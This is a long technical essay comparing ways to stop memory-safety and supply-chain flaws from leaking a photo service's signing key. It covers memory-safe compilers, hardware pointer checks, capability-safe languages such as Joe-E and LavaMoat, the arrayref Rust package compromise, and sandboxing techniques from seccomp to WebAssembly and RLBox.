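Fil-C is a compiler that makes C and C++ memory-safe with few or no changes to the source code. Fil-C's *InvisiCaps* explains the method. Each pointer has an ordinary address that the program sees and a hidden reference to the start of the object (a block of memory the program has reserved) that it may access. A header next to the object records where it ends. The program can do arithmetic on the address but can't alter the hidden reference, and every access has to fall between the object's start and end. When the program frees an object, Fil-C sets the recorded end equal to the start, so any later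 access fails. A garbage collector prevents the memory from being reused until no pointer refers to it.

If the photo company compiled its server this way, the server would stop at the copy during the caption attack and leak nothing. The attacker could still take the site down by uploading the file repeatedly.

An early version of Fil-C ran 200 times slower than normal C, and the current version runs about four times slower in bad cases. A forum comment by thesz quotes a test of nearly 9,000 small cryptographic benchmarks, in which code compiled with Fil-C typically took one to four times as many processor cycles as code compiled with ordinary Clang. Another commenter replied that this is probably close to a best case, since cryptographic code does little memory management. In *Fil-C*, Alden (2025) compiled the command shell Bash and noticed no difference in daily use, though Bash spends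 most of its time waiting for other programs. Fil-C also doubles the memory used by data structures that contain pointers.

The work is mostly recompiling, but every library the program uses must be recompiled too, because Fil-C's output does not link with code from other compilers. Alden also points out that the project is young and has a single active contributor. The photo company would be adding that contributor's compiler to its trusted computing base. However, the Fil-C project lists substantial programs that already work, including the Python interpreter and OpenSSH.

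*PTSan* (Davis, Lahtinen and Gordon, 2026) offers a compromise with lower overhead. It uses a real flaw in the image library ImageMagick to show what a check has to do. An attacker could choose an offset that made the program write far beyond its buffer, into the middle of another object. AddressSanitizer, a common testing tool, allows that write because it checks only whether the address is in use. PTSan checks whether this particular pointer may access that address. It numbers each object, stores the number in 16 spare bits of the pointer, and looks up the object's bounds in a table.

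PTSan slowed a demanding benchmark suite by 57% and raised its memory use by only 1.4%. It slowed a broader set of 149 programs by 31.5%, and server programs by 0 to 44%. PTSan gives each object a 16-bit number, so it can handle only 65,536 objects at a time, and seven of the 17 demanding benchmarks exceeded that limit. It can also miss a use after free once it has reused the freed object's number.

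Fil-C and PTSan both check the bounds of whole objects, so they can miss a read that goes past the intended data but stays inside the same object. If the photo server reads every upload into the same large buffer, the 59 extra bytes are in the same object as the file, and both tools allow the copy even though those bytes come from somebody else's earlier upload.

Programmers can close this gap by stating the real length in the source code. The Clang compiler's bounds-safety extension, which Apple developed, lets them write `char *__counted_by(left) text` to declare that `text` points to `left` bytes. The compiler either shows that an access stays within those bytes or inserts a check that stops the program if it doesn't. If `left` is five, the copy of 64 bytes fails even in a shared buffer. But if the programmer mistakenly takes `left` from the file's length field, which the attacker controls,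 the check compares that number with itself and doesn't stop the copy.

Microsoft's Checked C works similarly, and programmers can add its annotations a few functions at a time. It does not handle use after free, so *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (Laramore, Spracklen and Jadliwala, 2026) combined it with memory allocators that do. Rust beat these combinations on seven of nine benchmarks, and the protected C could be 1.5 to 4.5 times slower. Adding another tool, HWASAN, to Checked C crashed the programs immediately. These results count against stacking several protections, but they are weaker evidence about the overhead of bounds annotations alone.

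### Processors that check pointers

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, stores bounds in each pointer. A CHERI pointer is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a piece of memory and grants the right to use it. On a 64-bit machine it takes up 128 bits to make room for the bounds and permissions. The processor checks these on every access, and it clears a hidden validity bit if the program tries to build a pointer out of ordinary data. The caption over-read would therefore always stop at the end of the object.

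Freed memory is harder for CHERI because an old pointer still has valid bounds. Cornucopia Reloaded holds freed memory in quarantine while it searches the program for old pointers and invalidates them. *CHERI-D* (2026) reports that most programs that seldom allocate and free memory slow down only moderately under this scheme, but the worst benchmark took 104.6% longer. *CHERI-D* reduces the slowdown by storing an identifier with each object, which lets the program reuse memory immediately. *PoisonCap* (2026) instead overwrites freed objects with marked pointers. CHERI also requires some porting, because a lot of C code assumes that a pointer fits in 64 bits. *PoisonCap* had to change how seven benchmark programs handled pointers.

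Arm's Memory Tagging Extension keeps pointers at their usual size but gives a weaker guarantee. The processor attaches a 4-bit tag to each 16-byte piece of memory. When a program reserves a block, the allocator picks one of the 16 possible tags and puts it both on the block and in unused bits of the pointer. The processor compares the two tags at each access and stops the program if they differ.

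If the tags are random, a stray pointer has a 1/16 chance of carrying the same tag as the memory it reaches, so about 6.25% of bad accesses go unnoticed. HWASAN uses 8-bit tags, which lowers the chance to 1/256, or 0.39%, but it compares tags in software and runs far more slowly.

How much protection this gives depends on what happens after a crash. If the first crash leads someone to find and fix the flaw, the attacker has had one chance in sixteen. If the server restarts by itself and nobody looks at the log, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

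1 − (15/16)^*k*

which passes 95% at 47 attempts. An attacker could upload 47 photos in a minute. An allocator can improve on this by always giving neighbouring blocks different tags, so that a copy running into the next block always fails. That would stop the caption attack, but not an attacker who can choose a distant address, as in the ImageMagick flaw.

Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, combines memory tagging with other defences. Its allocators keep objects of different types apart, and the system tries to prevent attackers from learning the tags. The processor stops a program as soon as a tag doesn't match, whereas Arm's design also has a faster mode that reports mismatches later. Guessing tags is less useful to an attacker on a phone than on a server. An exploit that needs two independent correct guesses works about once in 256 attempts,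 and each failure crashes something on the target's device.

| Option | Out-of-bounds access | Use after free | Running cost | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust rewrite | Prevented, if unsafe code is correct | Prevented, if unsafe code is correct | About none for giflib | Translating, comparing, reviewing unsafe code |
| Fil-C | Stops at object's bounds | Stops | Up to about 4 times slower | Recompiling everything |
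| PTSan | Stops at object's bounds | Usually stops | 57% on demanding benchmarks | Recompiling |
| Bounds annotations | Stops at stated length | No protection | Varies with the program | Annotating the code |
| CHERI | Stops at object's bounds | Stops, with extra machinery | Worst benchmark took twice as long | New processors, some porting |
| Random 4-bit tags | Misses about 1 in 16 | Misses about 1 in 16 | Processor compares the tags | New processors, a suitable allocator |

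### Why Google left most old code alone

Google's argument from 2024 is that most of this effort should go into new code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in any program that is in use. If each remaining flaw has the same chance of coming to light in any given year, the density of flaws falls exponentially:

*d*(*t*) = *d*₀ e^(−*t*/*τ*)

Here *d*₀ is the density in new code, *t* is the code's age, and *τ* is the average time a flaw survives. With a *τ* of three years, the model predicts that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities would fall from 223 a year to 82 if nobody added any C or C++. They actually fell to 85. Android did add some C and C++, and it also gained other defences, so the match is partly luck, but three years is a reasonable value for an example.

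Suppose the photo company's decoder has 30,000 lines and is ten years old, and that new C has one flaw per thousand lines. The decoder started with 30 flaws and now has 30 × e^(−10/3), or about one. If the company adds 3,000 lines of C to support a new image format, it adds three flaws. Writing those 3,000 lines in Rust prevents more flaws than rewriting all 30,000 old ones, and about 28 times as many per line.

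Google therefore advised writing new code in memory-safe languages and leaving most old code in place. Vander Stoep reports that Android's 6.12 kernel includes its first production Rust driver. The same approach works for a single risky component. Google's *Bringing Rust to the Pixel Baseband* describes adding a Rust parser for internet address lookups to modem firmware that otherwise remains in C and C++.

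Code only counts as old if nobody has changed it recently. A patch introduced the overflow in giflib, so the library's age did not protect it.

### What changes when AI finds old flaws

The value of *τ* depends on who is searching and with what tools, and AI has changed both. Curtail's *Claude Mythos Is Now Hunting Your Memory-Safety Bugs*, a vendor's blog post, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos found an out-of-bounds write in the video library FFmpeg in April 2026. The flaw had survived for 16 years and more than five million automated tests. A single flaw this old does not refute the model, because with a *τ* of three years about one flaw in 200 lasts 16 years, and a large C library may have started with many hundreds of flaws.

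Google's comparison of its own tools is a bigger problem for the simple exponential model, which assumes that all flaws have the same chance of discovery. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports that over six months an AI system found 45 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and a fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of only 25%. In a separate experiment, the overlap was nearer 60%, but in both cases each tool found many flaws that the other missed. Chrome's engine changes constantly, so many of these flaws may be recent. Still, the result suggests that some flaws are more likely to be discovered than others.

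Suppose that 25 of the decoder's 30 original flaws were easy to find, with a *τ* of two years, and five were hard, with a *τ* of 30 years. After ten years, almost none of the easy ones would remain, but between three and four of the hard ones would. The company would have seen bug reports dwindle and concluded that the decoder had almost no flaws left. Whoever first ran an AI system that finds hard flaws easily would then turn up several in an afternoon.

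If the company searches its old code for flaws before attackers do, the code becomes safer and Google's advice holds up well, since fixing four flaws is less work than rewriting 30,000 lines. But a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no flaws remain. Widely shared libraries are harder to protect, because a fix has to reach every product that contains a copy before attackers exploit the flaw.

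AI has also made rewriting code cheaper, and Google based its advice partly on that cost. In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose using AI to rewrite widely used open-source libraries in Rust, prioritizing those with few resources. Those libraries need the most help, but many probably lack the tests and documentation that made curl easy to translate. Most of the cost of rewriting such libraries would come from verifying that the new version behaves like the old one.

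The case for leaving old code alone is now weakest for small libraries that read untrusted files, such as giflib, and remains fairly strong for large programs that attackers can barely reach. The photo company's decoder is in the same category as giflib, although it is ten times as long as giflib. The company could compile the decoder with Fil-C or PTSan during the translation, if the server can tolerate the slowdown. Even a perfect translation would leave the decoder in the same program as the secret key, where any line of the decoder could still read the key by legitimate means.

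## Capability-safe languages

The translated decoder could still read the secret key without being given its own permission, because it is part of the photo server, and the operating system lets the photo server open the key file.

Ambient authority is power that code has merely because of who runs it. In most languages, every library in a program has all the authority of the program. A reviewer who wants to know whether a decoder can leak a key therefore has to read the decoder and every library it calls, and read them again after each update. Leonard notes in *Lambda Capabilities* that even the software that generates a personal blog has too many dependencies for anyone to check this way.

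A capability-safe language removes ambient authority. Files and network connections are objects, and code can use an object only if it holds a reference to it. The reference is a capability, like a CHERI pointer, but it can stand for any resource, not just memory. This is the object-capability model. The idea goes back to a 1966 operating systems paper by Dennis and Van Horn, which Habitat Chronicles (2017) calls the probable "root of the family tree".

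### How code gets a reference

An object can get a reference to another object in three ways. It can create the other object, in which case it starts out as the only one with a reference. Its creator can give it references when constructing it. Or a third object can introduce the two by sending a message, which in most languages is a function call or its return value. *Google Caja* describes the standard example of an introduction, in which Alice calls Bob and passes him a reference to Carol. Alice can do this only if she already has references to both, so no object can grant access that it lacks.

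These rules hold only in a memory-safe language. In C, a program can turn any number into a pointer, so it might reach the key by guessing its address. Global variables would break the rules too, because every part of the program could read a reference stored in one.

With those loopholes closed, a reviewer can work out a limit on what a function can affect without reading it. If a program calls a function *f* with an argument *x*, then

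authority of *f*(*x*) ⊆ reach(*f*) ∪ reach(*x*)

where reach(*v*) is everything that code could get to by starting at *v* and following references. The function can also create new objects, but these give it no power over anything that existed before. An ordinary top-level function has no references of its own, so only its arguments matter.

Leonard applies this to a small web server whose main function takes two arguments, the network and a folder of web pages. From that line alone, a reviewer knows that the server can't touch any other file, although it might still attack other machines on the network. The next few lines use the network only to open a socket for incoming connections, then pass that socket and a function for fetching pages to the HTTP library. The reviewer therefore knows, without reading the library's code, that it can't make outgoing connections.

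The limit usually overstates what the code can do. The function for fetching pages holds a reference to the folder, so judging by references alone, the library could change the pages. The reviewer can rule this out by reading that one function, which only loads files. Programmers can deliberately use wrappers like this to grant less power than they have. A wrapper might allow reading but not writing, stop working after three uses, or let its owner switch it off.

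### Joe-E

Mettler, Wagner and Close showed in *Joe-E* that removing features from a popular language can make it capability-safe. Joe-E is a subset of Java, so the standard compiler and tools work on it unchanged. A separate verifier checks each source file on its own and reports any forbidden feature as an error.

Their first example is a `Log` object that keeps its text in a private field and has one public method, which adds an entry. Java doesn't guarantee that other code can't delete entries, because its reflection feature lets code ignore the word "private", and a native method, written in a language such as C, can change anything in memory. To be sure that entries can't be deleted, a reviewer would have to read the whole Java program, but in Joe-E the reviewer only has to read the `Log` class, which is about ten lines long.

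The main restrictions all protect this kind of local reasoning:

| What Joe-E forbids | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Native methods | Code could forge a reference or overwrite any object |
| Global variables that can change or lead to something that can | Any line of the program could use or corrupt what they hold |
| Library calls that reach files or the network without a capability | Any code could open the key file by name |
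| Reflection that ignores `private` | Code could reach inside the log |
| Exceptions that carry changeable objects | A capability could escape when something fails |
| Catching serious errors, such as running out of memory | Code could exploit an object that the error left half-updated |

Joe-E requires exceptions to be immutable, so they can't contain a `File` object. Suppose the company's link-signing code passes the key's `File` object to a helper function, and the helper throws an exception that contains the object. Without the rule, if the signing code didn't catch the exception, the code that asked for the link would receive it and gain access to the key file. Nothing in the signing code would show that this could happen. However, Joe-E controls only where capabilities go, not information, so a malicious helper could still read the key and copy it into the error message, which is immutable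 text.

The rule about errors stops a subtler attack, in which the attacker's code calls itself until the program has almost no memory left, then calls the target object so that memory runs out partway through an update. In Java, the attacker can catch the error and keep using the inconsistent object, but in Joe-E no code runs after such an error. For the same reason, Joe-E bans `finally`, Java's keyword for clean-up code that runs even after a failure.

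### Taming the library, and the DarpaBrowser review

Java's standard library assumes ambient authority. Any code can create a `File` from a name and then read, overwrite or delete that file. Mettler and colleagues therefore had to go through the library and decide which methods were safe to allow, a process they call taming.

Some of the dangers are easy to overlook. A `File` has a method that returns the folder containing it, so code with access to one photo could climb to the top of the disk and reach everything. Code can also create a `File` from a folder and a name. This normally finds only files inside that folder, but if the folder is missing (`null` in Java), the library treats the name as a path from the top of the disk. Joe-E blocks both operations and provides a wrapper for the second that first checks that there is a folder.

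People have made mistakes before in taming, the work of deciding which library methods a capability-safe language should permit. In 2002, Tribble and Wagner, who later worked on Joe-E, reviewed the security of the DarpaBrowser, an experimental web browser built under a DARPA research contract. It was designed in part to limit the damage from a hostile rendering engine, the part that draws web pages, and it relied on E, an earlier object-capability language. Mettler and colleagues report that the review found a number of methods on E's permitted list that broke the capability rules. No checker could have caught these mistakes, because a checker takes the list as its definition of what is safe. For Joe-E, Mettler and colleagues left out any method they were unsure of, but they concede that they may have let something unsafe through and call taming a substantial weakness of their approach.

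A designer of Chromium's security raised a different objection to the DarpaBrowser in Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview*. The browser was meant to keep a benign web page safe even when the engine rendering it was compromised. The designer argued that this goal makes the privileged part of the browser as complex as the rendering engine, so it is unclear how much security the design adds. A reviewer gains little from skipping the engine if the code that confines it is just as complex.

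### What the Joe-E and Capsules reviews found

Mettler and colleagues ported an HTML parser of more than 10,000 lines to Joe-E. They also describe Waterken, a server that hosts applications whose owners don't trust each other, which has about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of ordinary Java. The restrictions caused them no serious trouble, and they came to prefer their replacement for `finally`. But they knew the language better than anyone, and they didn't time reviewers or compare how many flaws people find in Joe-E and in Java. The 4,000 lines of Java, nearly a quarter of Waterken, still need a full review because Java code can break any of Joe-E's guarantees. Mettler and colleagues expect most existing Java code to fail the verifier, and recommend Joe-E only for new code.

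Krishnamurthy, Mettler and Wagner (2010) describe a review more fully in *Fine-Grained Privilege Separation for Web Applications*. They built Capsules, a web application framework written mostly in Joe-E, and used it for a webmail service with eight components, such as one for reading messages and one for deleting them. A configuration file lists which stored items each component may read or change.

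They then tried to show that someone without Alice's password could not change her mailbox, except by sending her an email, and could learn nothing about the content of her messages. They assumed that the programmers who wrote the components might be working with the attacker. They wrote out an argument for each of the two properties and checked that the code satisfied every assumption in it, rather than searching for bugs.

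A new session in the service has no access to any mailbox. It has an object that returns a user's mailbox when given the right password and then disables itself, so the session can never open a second mailbox. Only the start-up code and the delete component can change Alice's files, and the delete component can do so only in her own session. The reviewers also had to read the few objects that sessions share, including the code that creates accounts.

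When checking the privacy property, the reviewers found that only two components could read messages. One of these puts the names of message files into web addresses, which a malicious site can sometimes see. The reviewers concluded that the names reveal something about timing but nothing about content, so the property still held as worded.

The result is encouraging, but the reviewers had designed the framework themselves and were reviewing their own small program. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say they don't know whether the approach would make such a review practical for a large application. Capsules also reduced the number of requests the server could handle by about 20% in a test that listed 1,000 messages. More seriously, Capsules didn't support databases, because its designers had no good way to give each component access to only the records it needed. Most web applications, presumably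 including the photo service, depend on a database.

### A photo decoder that receives only bytes

Mettler and colleagues use an untrusted image decoder as one of their examples. For the photo service, a similar interface could look like this:

```java
public interface Decoder extends Immutable {
    void decode(byte[] file, byte[] output);
}
```

The decoder receives a copy of the uploaded file and a buffer for the pixels and the caption. Marking the decoder `Immutable` makes the verifier check that it has no mutable state, so it can't keep anything from one upload to the next. If the decoder passes the verifier and the server uses it only through this interface, a reviewer can conclude from these three lines that it can't read the key, contact another computer or tamper with other photos, even if an attacker wrote it. The caption attack fails too, because Java checks the bounds of every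 array.

The reviewer still has to look at the code that calls the decoder. If the server reuses an output buffer without clearing it, the decoder can read the previous customer's photo and copy it into the current one. Joe-E doesn't limit how much time or memory code uses, so a huge image could still bring the server down. The file also contains the photographer's home coordinates, which a malicious decoder could hide in the pixels for its author to read off the public page.

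### The confused deputy

A program that acts for other people often has more authority than they do, and an attacker may be able to trick it into misusing that authority. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. Suppose a visitor to the photo site asks for a picture called `../keys/signing.key`, in which the two dots mean "go up one folder". If the server simply adds this name to the path of its photo folder, it will open the key file and send it to the visitor. The operating system allows this because the server needs to read that file to sign links. Leonard describes the same attack on a web server's encryption key.

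The server could reject names containing two dots, but its programmers would have to remember the check everywhere they open a file. The underlying problem is that the visitor chooses the name while the server supplies the authority. A capability is a single reference that both identifies a resource and grants the authority to use it. The code that handles photo requests gets a reference to the photo folder and can open only what is inside it, and the code that signs links gets the key. The visitor's request then fails even if the programmer forgot to check the name.

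This works only if the references are narrow enough. If the request handler has a reference to all albums, a visitor can still request somebody else's private album, and a handler that doesn't check permission will deliver it. Capsules avoids the equivalent mistake by giving each session one user's mailbox. The access a reference grants also isn't always obvious. In Eio, a library Leonard is developing for the OCaml language, code that appears to pass on only an "uploads" folder also passes on the folder above it. Leonard chose this to avoid breaking programs that use symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, but isn't entirely happy with it.

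OCaml itself doesn't enforce capabilities, so a malicious library can ignore Eio and open files directly. In a language like that, capability style helps protect benign code from malicious input, but it doesn't restrict malicious code.

### The arrayref attack

Attackers often deliver malicious code in packages, the libraries that programmers publish for others to reuse. On 20 August 2026, a new version of arrayref, a small and widely used Rust package, appeared under its maintainer's account. Goregaokar (2026), writing for Rust's security team in *Supply chain attack on arrayref*, thinks someone had probably compromised the maintainer's computer or credentials. The new version depended on proc-macro1, a package whose name imitates that of the legitimate proc-macro2. According to Wiz's *arrayref and other rust crates hijacked in supply chain attack*, arrayref had never had a dependency in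 its ten-year history.

The malware arrived through proc-macro1's build script, a program that runs on the programmer's computer while Rust's tools prepare the package. As JFrog's *Compromised Rust crates on crates.io silently execute malware at build time* explains, build scripts run automatically, even when a programmer uses the tools only to check code for mistakes. So the attack could succeed before anyone ran the program that used arrayref.

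Memory safety was irrelevant here because the script downloaded a file from the internet, which Rust allows any program to do. The script already had the authority of whoever started the build, so it didn't need a buffer overflow to gain control of the computer.

The malicious version was online for 86 minutes. RustSec's *arrayref 0.3.10 was removed from crates.io due to a malicious dependency* (2026) counts 2,285 downloads, less than 10% of all arrayref downloads. Most projects kept getting an older version because they had a lockfile, which records the exact version of each package to use. Human reaction was slower, and by Goregaokar's timeline, the attacker published infected versions of two more packages about 20 minutes after the security team received its first report about proc-macro1.

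A capability-safe version of Rust would have left arrayref with almost no power inside a finished program, since it only helps programmers refer to parts of arrays and needs no access to files or the network. But this attack took place during the build. To stop it, the build tools would also have had to give each script only the files and connections that somebody had chosen to pass to it.

### LavaMoat and Hardened JavaScript

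JavaScript programmers can already restrict packages at both stages. Their packages can contain install scripts, which resemble Rust's build scripts. LavaMoat, a set of tools from the makers of the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, blocks these scripts unless the programmer has allowed them. OpenTelemetry's *Supply-chain security* describes a worm that spread through npm, the main JavaScript package registry, in the same month as the arrayref attack. The worm ran install scripts that stole credentials and used those credentials to spread, so blocking the scripts would have been useful.

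At runtime, LavaMoat relies on Hardened JavaScript (SES). Normally, all packages in a JavaScript program share built-in objects such as `Array`, and any package can change how they behave for the others. Hardened JavaScript prevents this by freezing these objects. LavaMoat then puts each package in its own compartment, where it can use only what other code passes to it or what a policy file allows.

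OtterSec's *How to survive supply-chain attacks* gives an example policy that allows a package for encoding Ethereum cryptocurrency data to use only one built-in feature, which turns text into bytes. If an attacker took over the package, it couldn't send anything over the network. But it could still return the wrong bytes, and in a wallet those bytes might send a payment to the wrong person, so OtterSec's conclusion that malware in a dependency "cannot compromise the application" is too strong.

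LavaMoat can also generate the policy file automatically. This saves a lot of work, but a programmer who regenerates the file after a malicious update may grant the malware all the access it needs. Someone has to notice that a package for handling arrays now requires network access. This takes some judgement, though far less than finding the malware by reading every package.

*NodeShield* (2025) applies a similar idea to Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. It controls whether each dependency can use broad categories of resources, such as files, the network and system commands. Permission to run commands is especially dangerous because a command starts a separate program, which can use all the other resources without NodeShield's control.

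### Why few programmers use capability-safe languages

Capabilities are 60 years old, and *Reasoning about External Calls* (2025) lists languages that have adopted the object-capability model, including E, Joe-E, Newspeak and Wyvern. Most programmers have never used any of these languages. *PermRust* (2025), which proposes permissions for individual Rust libraries, attributes this to the design of some earlier languages, which tied programmers to one style of programming. Several also made programs slower or banned familiar features.

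Joe-E mostly avoided these problems by staying close to Java and doing most of its checks before the program runs. It had trouble with libraries instead. Programmers choose Java partly for its many libraries, but only a handful were available in Joe-E because someone had to tame each one by hand. AI tools could probably speed this up, as they have with C-to-Rust translation, but the DarpaBrowser review shows why somebody would still need to check their decisions.

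Programmers also have to design software differently. Mettler and colleagues consider this the greatest challenge in using Joe-E and suggest that an expert could design the interfaces between modules while less specialised programmers write the modules. A common complaint is that code becomes cluttered when every function needs its resources passed in. Leonard thinks people exaggerate this, since programs already pass around database connections and open files. Default settings are harder to handle. An encryption library may be designed to find the system's security certificates by itself, but their location varies between systems, so it would need permission to read the whole disk.

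Early adopters also see little benefit. One ordinary Java component in a Joe-E program is still unrestricted, so reviewers must read it before they can tell the limits of what the program can do. LavaMoat is easier to adopt because it works with packages people already use. Some researchers now track capabilities in a language's types so that the compiler can enforce them. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) applies this approach to AI agents.

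None of these languages can restrict the photo company's decoder while it is still in C. C code can forge pointers, so passing it only two buffers doesn't stop it from finding the key elsewhere in the server's memory. Until the translation is finished, the company has to confine the decoder from outside, for example by running it in a separate process without access to the key.

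## Sandboxing

A sandbox limits what the code inside it can read, write or call. Whoever builds one assumes that the code is faulty, or that an attacker has already taken it over, and tries to limit the damage. The photo company can therefore protect its key before anyone finds the missing length check in the C decoder or finishes the Rust translation. But it has to build the sandbox and check whatever comes out of it.

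### A separate process with few system calls

The usual sandbox is a separate process, a running program that the operating system gives its own memory. The processor looks up every address a process uses in tables that the operating system controls, and the decoder's tables have no entries for the photo server's memory. The caption attack can then return only bytes from the decoder's own memory. The company has to start the decoder as a fresh program, because on Linux a process that splits off from the server begins with a copy of the server's memory, including the key.

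Even if the decoder has separate memory, an attacker who controls it could still use it to open the key file. Opening a file requires a system call, which is a request to the operating system, and the company can filter these calls with a Linux feature called seccomp-bpf. The company could allow the decoder to use connections that are already open, reserve memory and exit, and have Linux kill the process if it tries anything else. The filter can check the numbers passed with a call but can't follow a pointer to a file name, so it can't allow "open" for photos and forbid it for the key. Instead, the server opens the photo and passes the open file to the decoder as a capability.

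The operating system can also limit how much memory and processor time a process uses. The image of 100,000 pixels a side would then crash one decoder while the rest of the site kept running.

All major browsers run web pages in sandboxed processes, but according to Mozilla's *WebAssembly and Back Again* (2021), attackers routinely chain two flaws to escape. They use one to take over the sandboxed process and another to attack either the operating system or a more privileged process that exchanges messages with the compromised one.

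The main drawback of a separate process is the time it takes to call it. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) reports 0.02 microseconds for an ordinary function call and 7.4 for a call to another process. Having the waiting process check continuously for work reduced the latter to 0.47 microseconds, but this keeps a processor core busy.

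Firefox decodes a JPEG image row by row as the data arrives. At one slow call per row, the calls alone would take 22 milliseconds for a photo with 3,000 rows. The photo server has the whole file before it starts, so it can make a single call per photo, which adds very little delay. Creating a process took about two milliseconds, which is also tolerable for an upload. A separate process therefore suits the photo company, but a browser that makes thousands of small calls needs a sandbox with less overhead per call.

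### Masking every address

*Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) showed how to confine untrusted code within the same process as the program that uses it. The technique, software fault isolation, reserves a region of the program's memory for the untrusted code. Before each write in that code, a modified compiler inserts instructions that force the target address into the reserved region.

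Suppose the photo server gives the decoder a region of 256 MB starting at address 0x20000000. The prefix "0x" marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit stands for four bits. The region ends at 0x2FFFFFFF, so it contains exactly those eight-digit addresses that begin with 2. Now suppose the decoder tries to write to 0x7FFF1234, which belongs to the server. Two inserted instructions change the address first:

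```
0x7FFF1234 AND 0x0FFFFFFF = 0x0FFF1234
0x0FFF1234 OR  0x20000000 = 0x2FFF1234
```

The AND clears the first digit and keeps the other seven, and the OR sets the first digit to 2. The write lands at 0x2FFF1234, inside the region. An address already in the region, such as 0x20001234, is unchanged, so a correct program works as before.

Masking lets a stray write go ahead without detecting the error. The write may corrupt the decoder's own data, but it can't touch the server's. Wahbe and colleagues also describe a version that checks the address and stops the program if the address is wrong. This helps programmers find bugs but takes four instructions instead of two.

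The compiler treats computed jumps the same way, using a separate code region that the module can't overwrite. The module also can't make system calls directly. It has to send them to trusted code, which checks whether each call is safe.

An attacker who controls the decoder might try to skip the masking by jumping straight to a write. To prevent this, the compiler reserves a register, one of the processor's few built-in slots for numbers, for masked addresses only, and every write takes its address from that register. If the attacker jumps to the write, the register still contains an earlier masked address, so the data lands in the region. Jumping to the OR instruction doesn't help either, because the address's first digit is already 2.

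On a set of benchmark programs, masking writes and jumps added an average of 4.3% to the running time. Masking reads as well raised the overhead to about 22% on one of the two test machines and 18% on the other. The photo company would have to mask reads despite the higher overhead, because the caption attack reads the key, which a sandbox that masks only writes would allow.

Calls in and out of the region were much faster than calls between processes. On one machine they took 1.1 microseconds, compared with 205 for a round trip between processes. Wahbe and colleagues also tested the Postgres database with add-on code for handling polygons. Isolating that code slowed four queries by 1.7% to 5.7%, while they estimated that using separate processes would have slowed them by 19% to 39%.

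### Why a small verifier is enough

The company doesn't have to trust the modified compiler, because a separate verifier checks the finished machine code before the server loads it. For every instruction that changes the reserved register, the verifier checks that the register holds a properly masked address by the next write or jump. It also checks that every write to a computed address uses that register. If it can't confirm both conditions, it rejects the module.

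The verifier checks only which instructions appear in the program's text and in what order, so Rice's theorem does not rule it out. It needs no information about what an image is or which addresses the decoder will compute. It rejects nearly all ordinary machine code, including harmless code, but programs can be recompiled into a form it accepts. The verifier is far smaller than a compiler, and *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) applies formal proof to such a system.

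### Native Client and WebAssembly

The 1993 technique worked only on RISC processors, as McCamant and Morrisett note in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture*. Instructions on the RISC machines that Wahbe and colleagues used all have the same length, so it is clear where each one starts. Instructions on the x86 processors in most PCs and servers vary in length, and the same bytes can mean different things depending on where the processor starts reading. For example, the bytes B8 CD 80 00 00 put the number 32,973 into a register. If an attacker jumps to the second byte, the processor reads CD 80, which is a Linux system call.

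Morrisett told The Register (2011) that checking every possible reading of the code was infeasible, so the solution was to force instructions into alignment. The compiler adds padding so that no instruction crosses a 32-byte boundary. Before each computed jump, the code clears the last five bits of the target address, which rounds it down to a multiple of 32. The jump can then land only on one of these boundaries, where the verifier has also started reading.

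Google built on this idea in Native Client, which let web pages run compiled x86 code. *Native Client* (Yee, Sehr and colleagues, 2009) aimed to match the speed of ordinary programs while keeping the browser's safety. The original version used the x86 processor's segment registers to confine reads and writes, so their addresses didn't need masking. According to Morrisett, the sandbox slowed programs by only about 5%.

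Google later dropped Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, which browsers from different companies support. A WebAssembly module contains portable bytecode, which the browser checks and then compiles for the local processor. The checker confirms that each instruction receives values of the right type and that each jump or direct call has a valid target. Memory addresses are positions within a single block called linear memory. According to *WebAssembly Based Portable and Secure Sensor Interface for Internet of Things* (2026), the runtime checks that every access falls within that block and halts the program if one does not.

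| Sandbox | What the verifier reads | What it confirms | Is the compiler trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 prototype | MIPS machine code | Writes and computed jumps use masked addresses | No |
| Native Client | x86 machine code | Instructions are permitted and aligned, and jumps have valid targets | No |
| WebAssembly | Bytecode | Types match, and jumps and calls have valid targets | Yes, because it inserts the memory checks |

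WebAssembly code also has no ambient authority. It can open a file or a network connection only through functions that the host program has given it.

However, a C program compiled to WebAssembly keeps its memory errors. *WADE* (2026) points out that linear memory lacks some familiar defences. For instance, an ordinary program can mark its constants read-only, but all data in linear memory stays writable. The photo decoder's overflow could still corrupt the decoder, perhaps more easily than before, but the damage would stay inside the block.

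### RLBox in Firefox

Firefox relies on dozens of third-party libraries, most written in C. Narayan and colleagues developed RLBox to isolate such libraries without rewriting them. In their research version, they sandboxed six, including the JPEG and PNG decoders, and compared software fault isolation with separate processes.

On a sample of 11 websites, pages loaded 3% more slowly with software fault isolation and 13% more slowly with process isolation. Peak memory use rose by 25% with software fault isolation and 18% with process isolation, but only briefly, because Firefox can destroy a sandbox once the content is decoded. Without a faster method of calling the sandboxed processes, the slowdown from process isolation would have been 167%.

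The effect on image decoding alone was larger. Most JPEGs took 23% to 32% longer with software fault isolation, and some highly compressed ones took about 80% longer. Even then the difference was less than 1.5 milliseconds per image.

The version that Firefox ships uses WebAssembly. Mozilla compiles a library to WebAssembly, translates the result back into C and compiles that with the rest of the browser. The translated C contains the memory checks, so Firefox needs no separate WebAssembly engine for these libraries. The first sandboxed library to ship was Graphite, which arranges the letters of certain complex scripts. Its code ran 85% slower in the sandbox, but Narayan and colleagues judged that users wouldn't notice, since fonts account for little of a page's load time.

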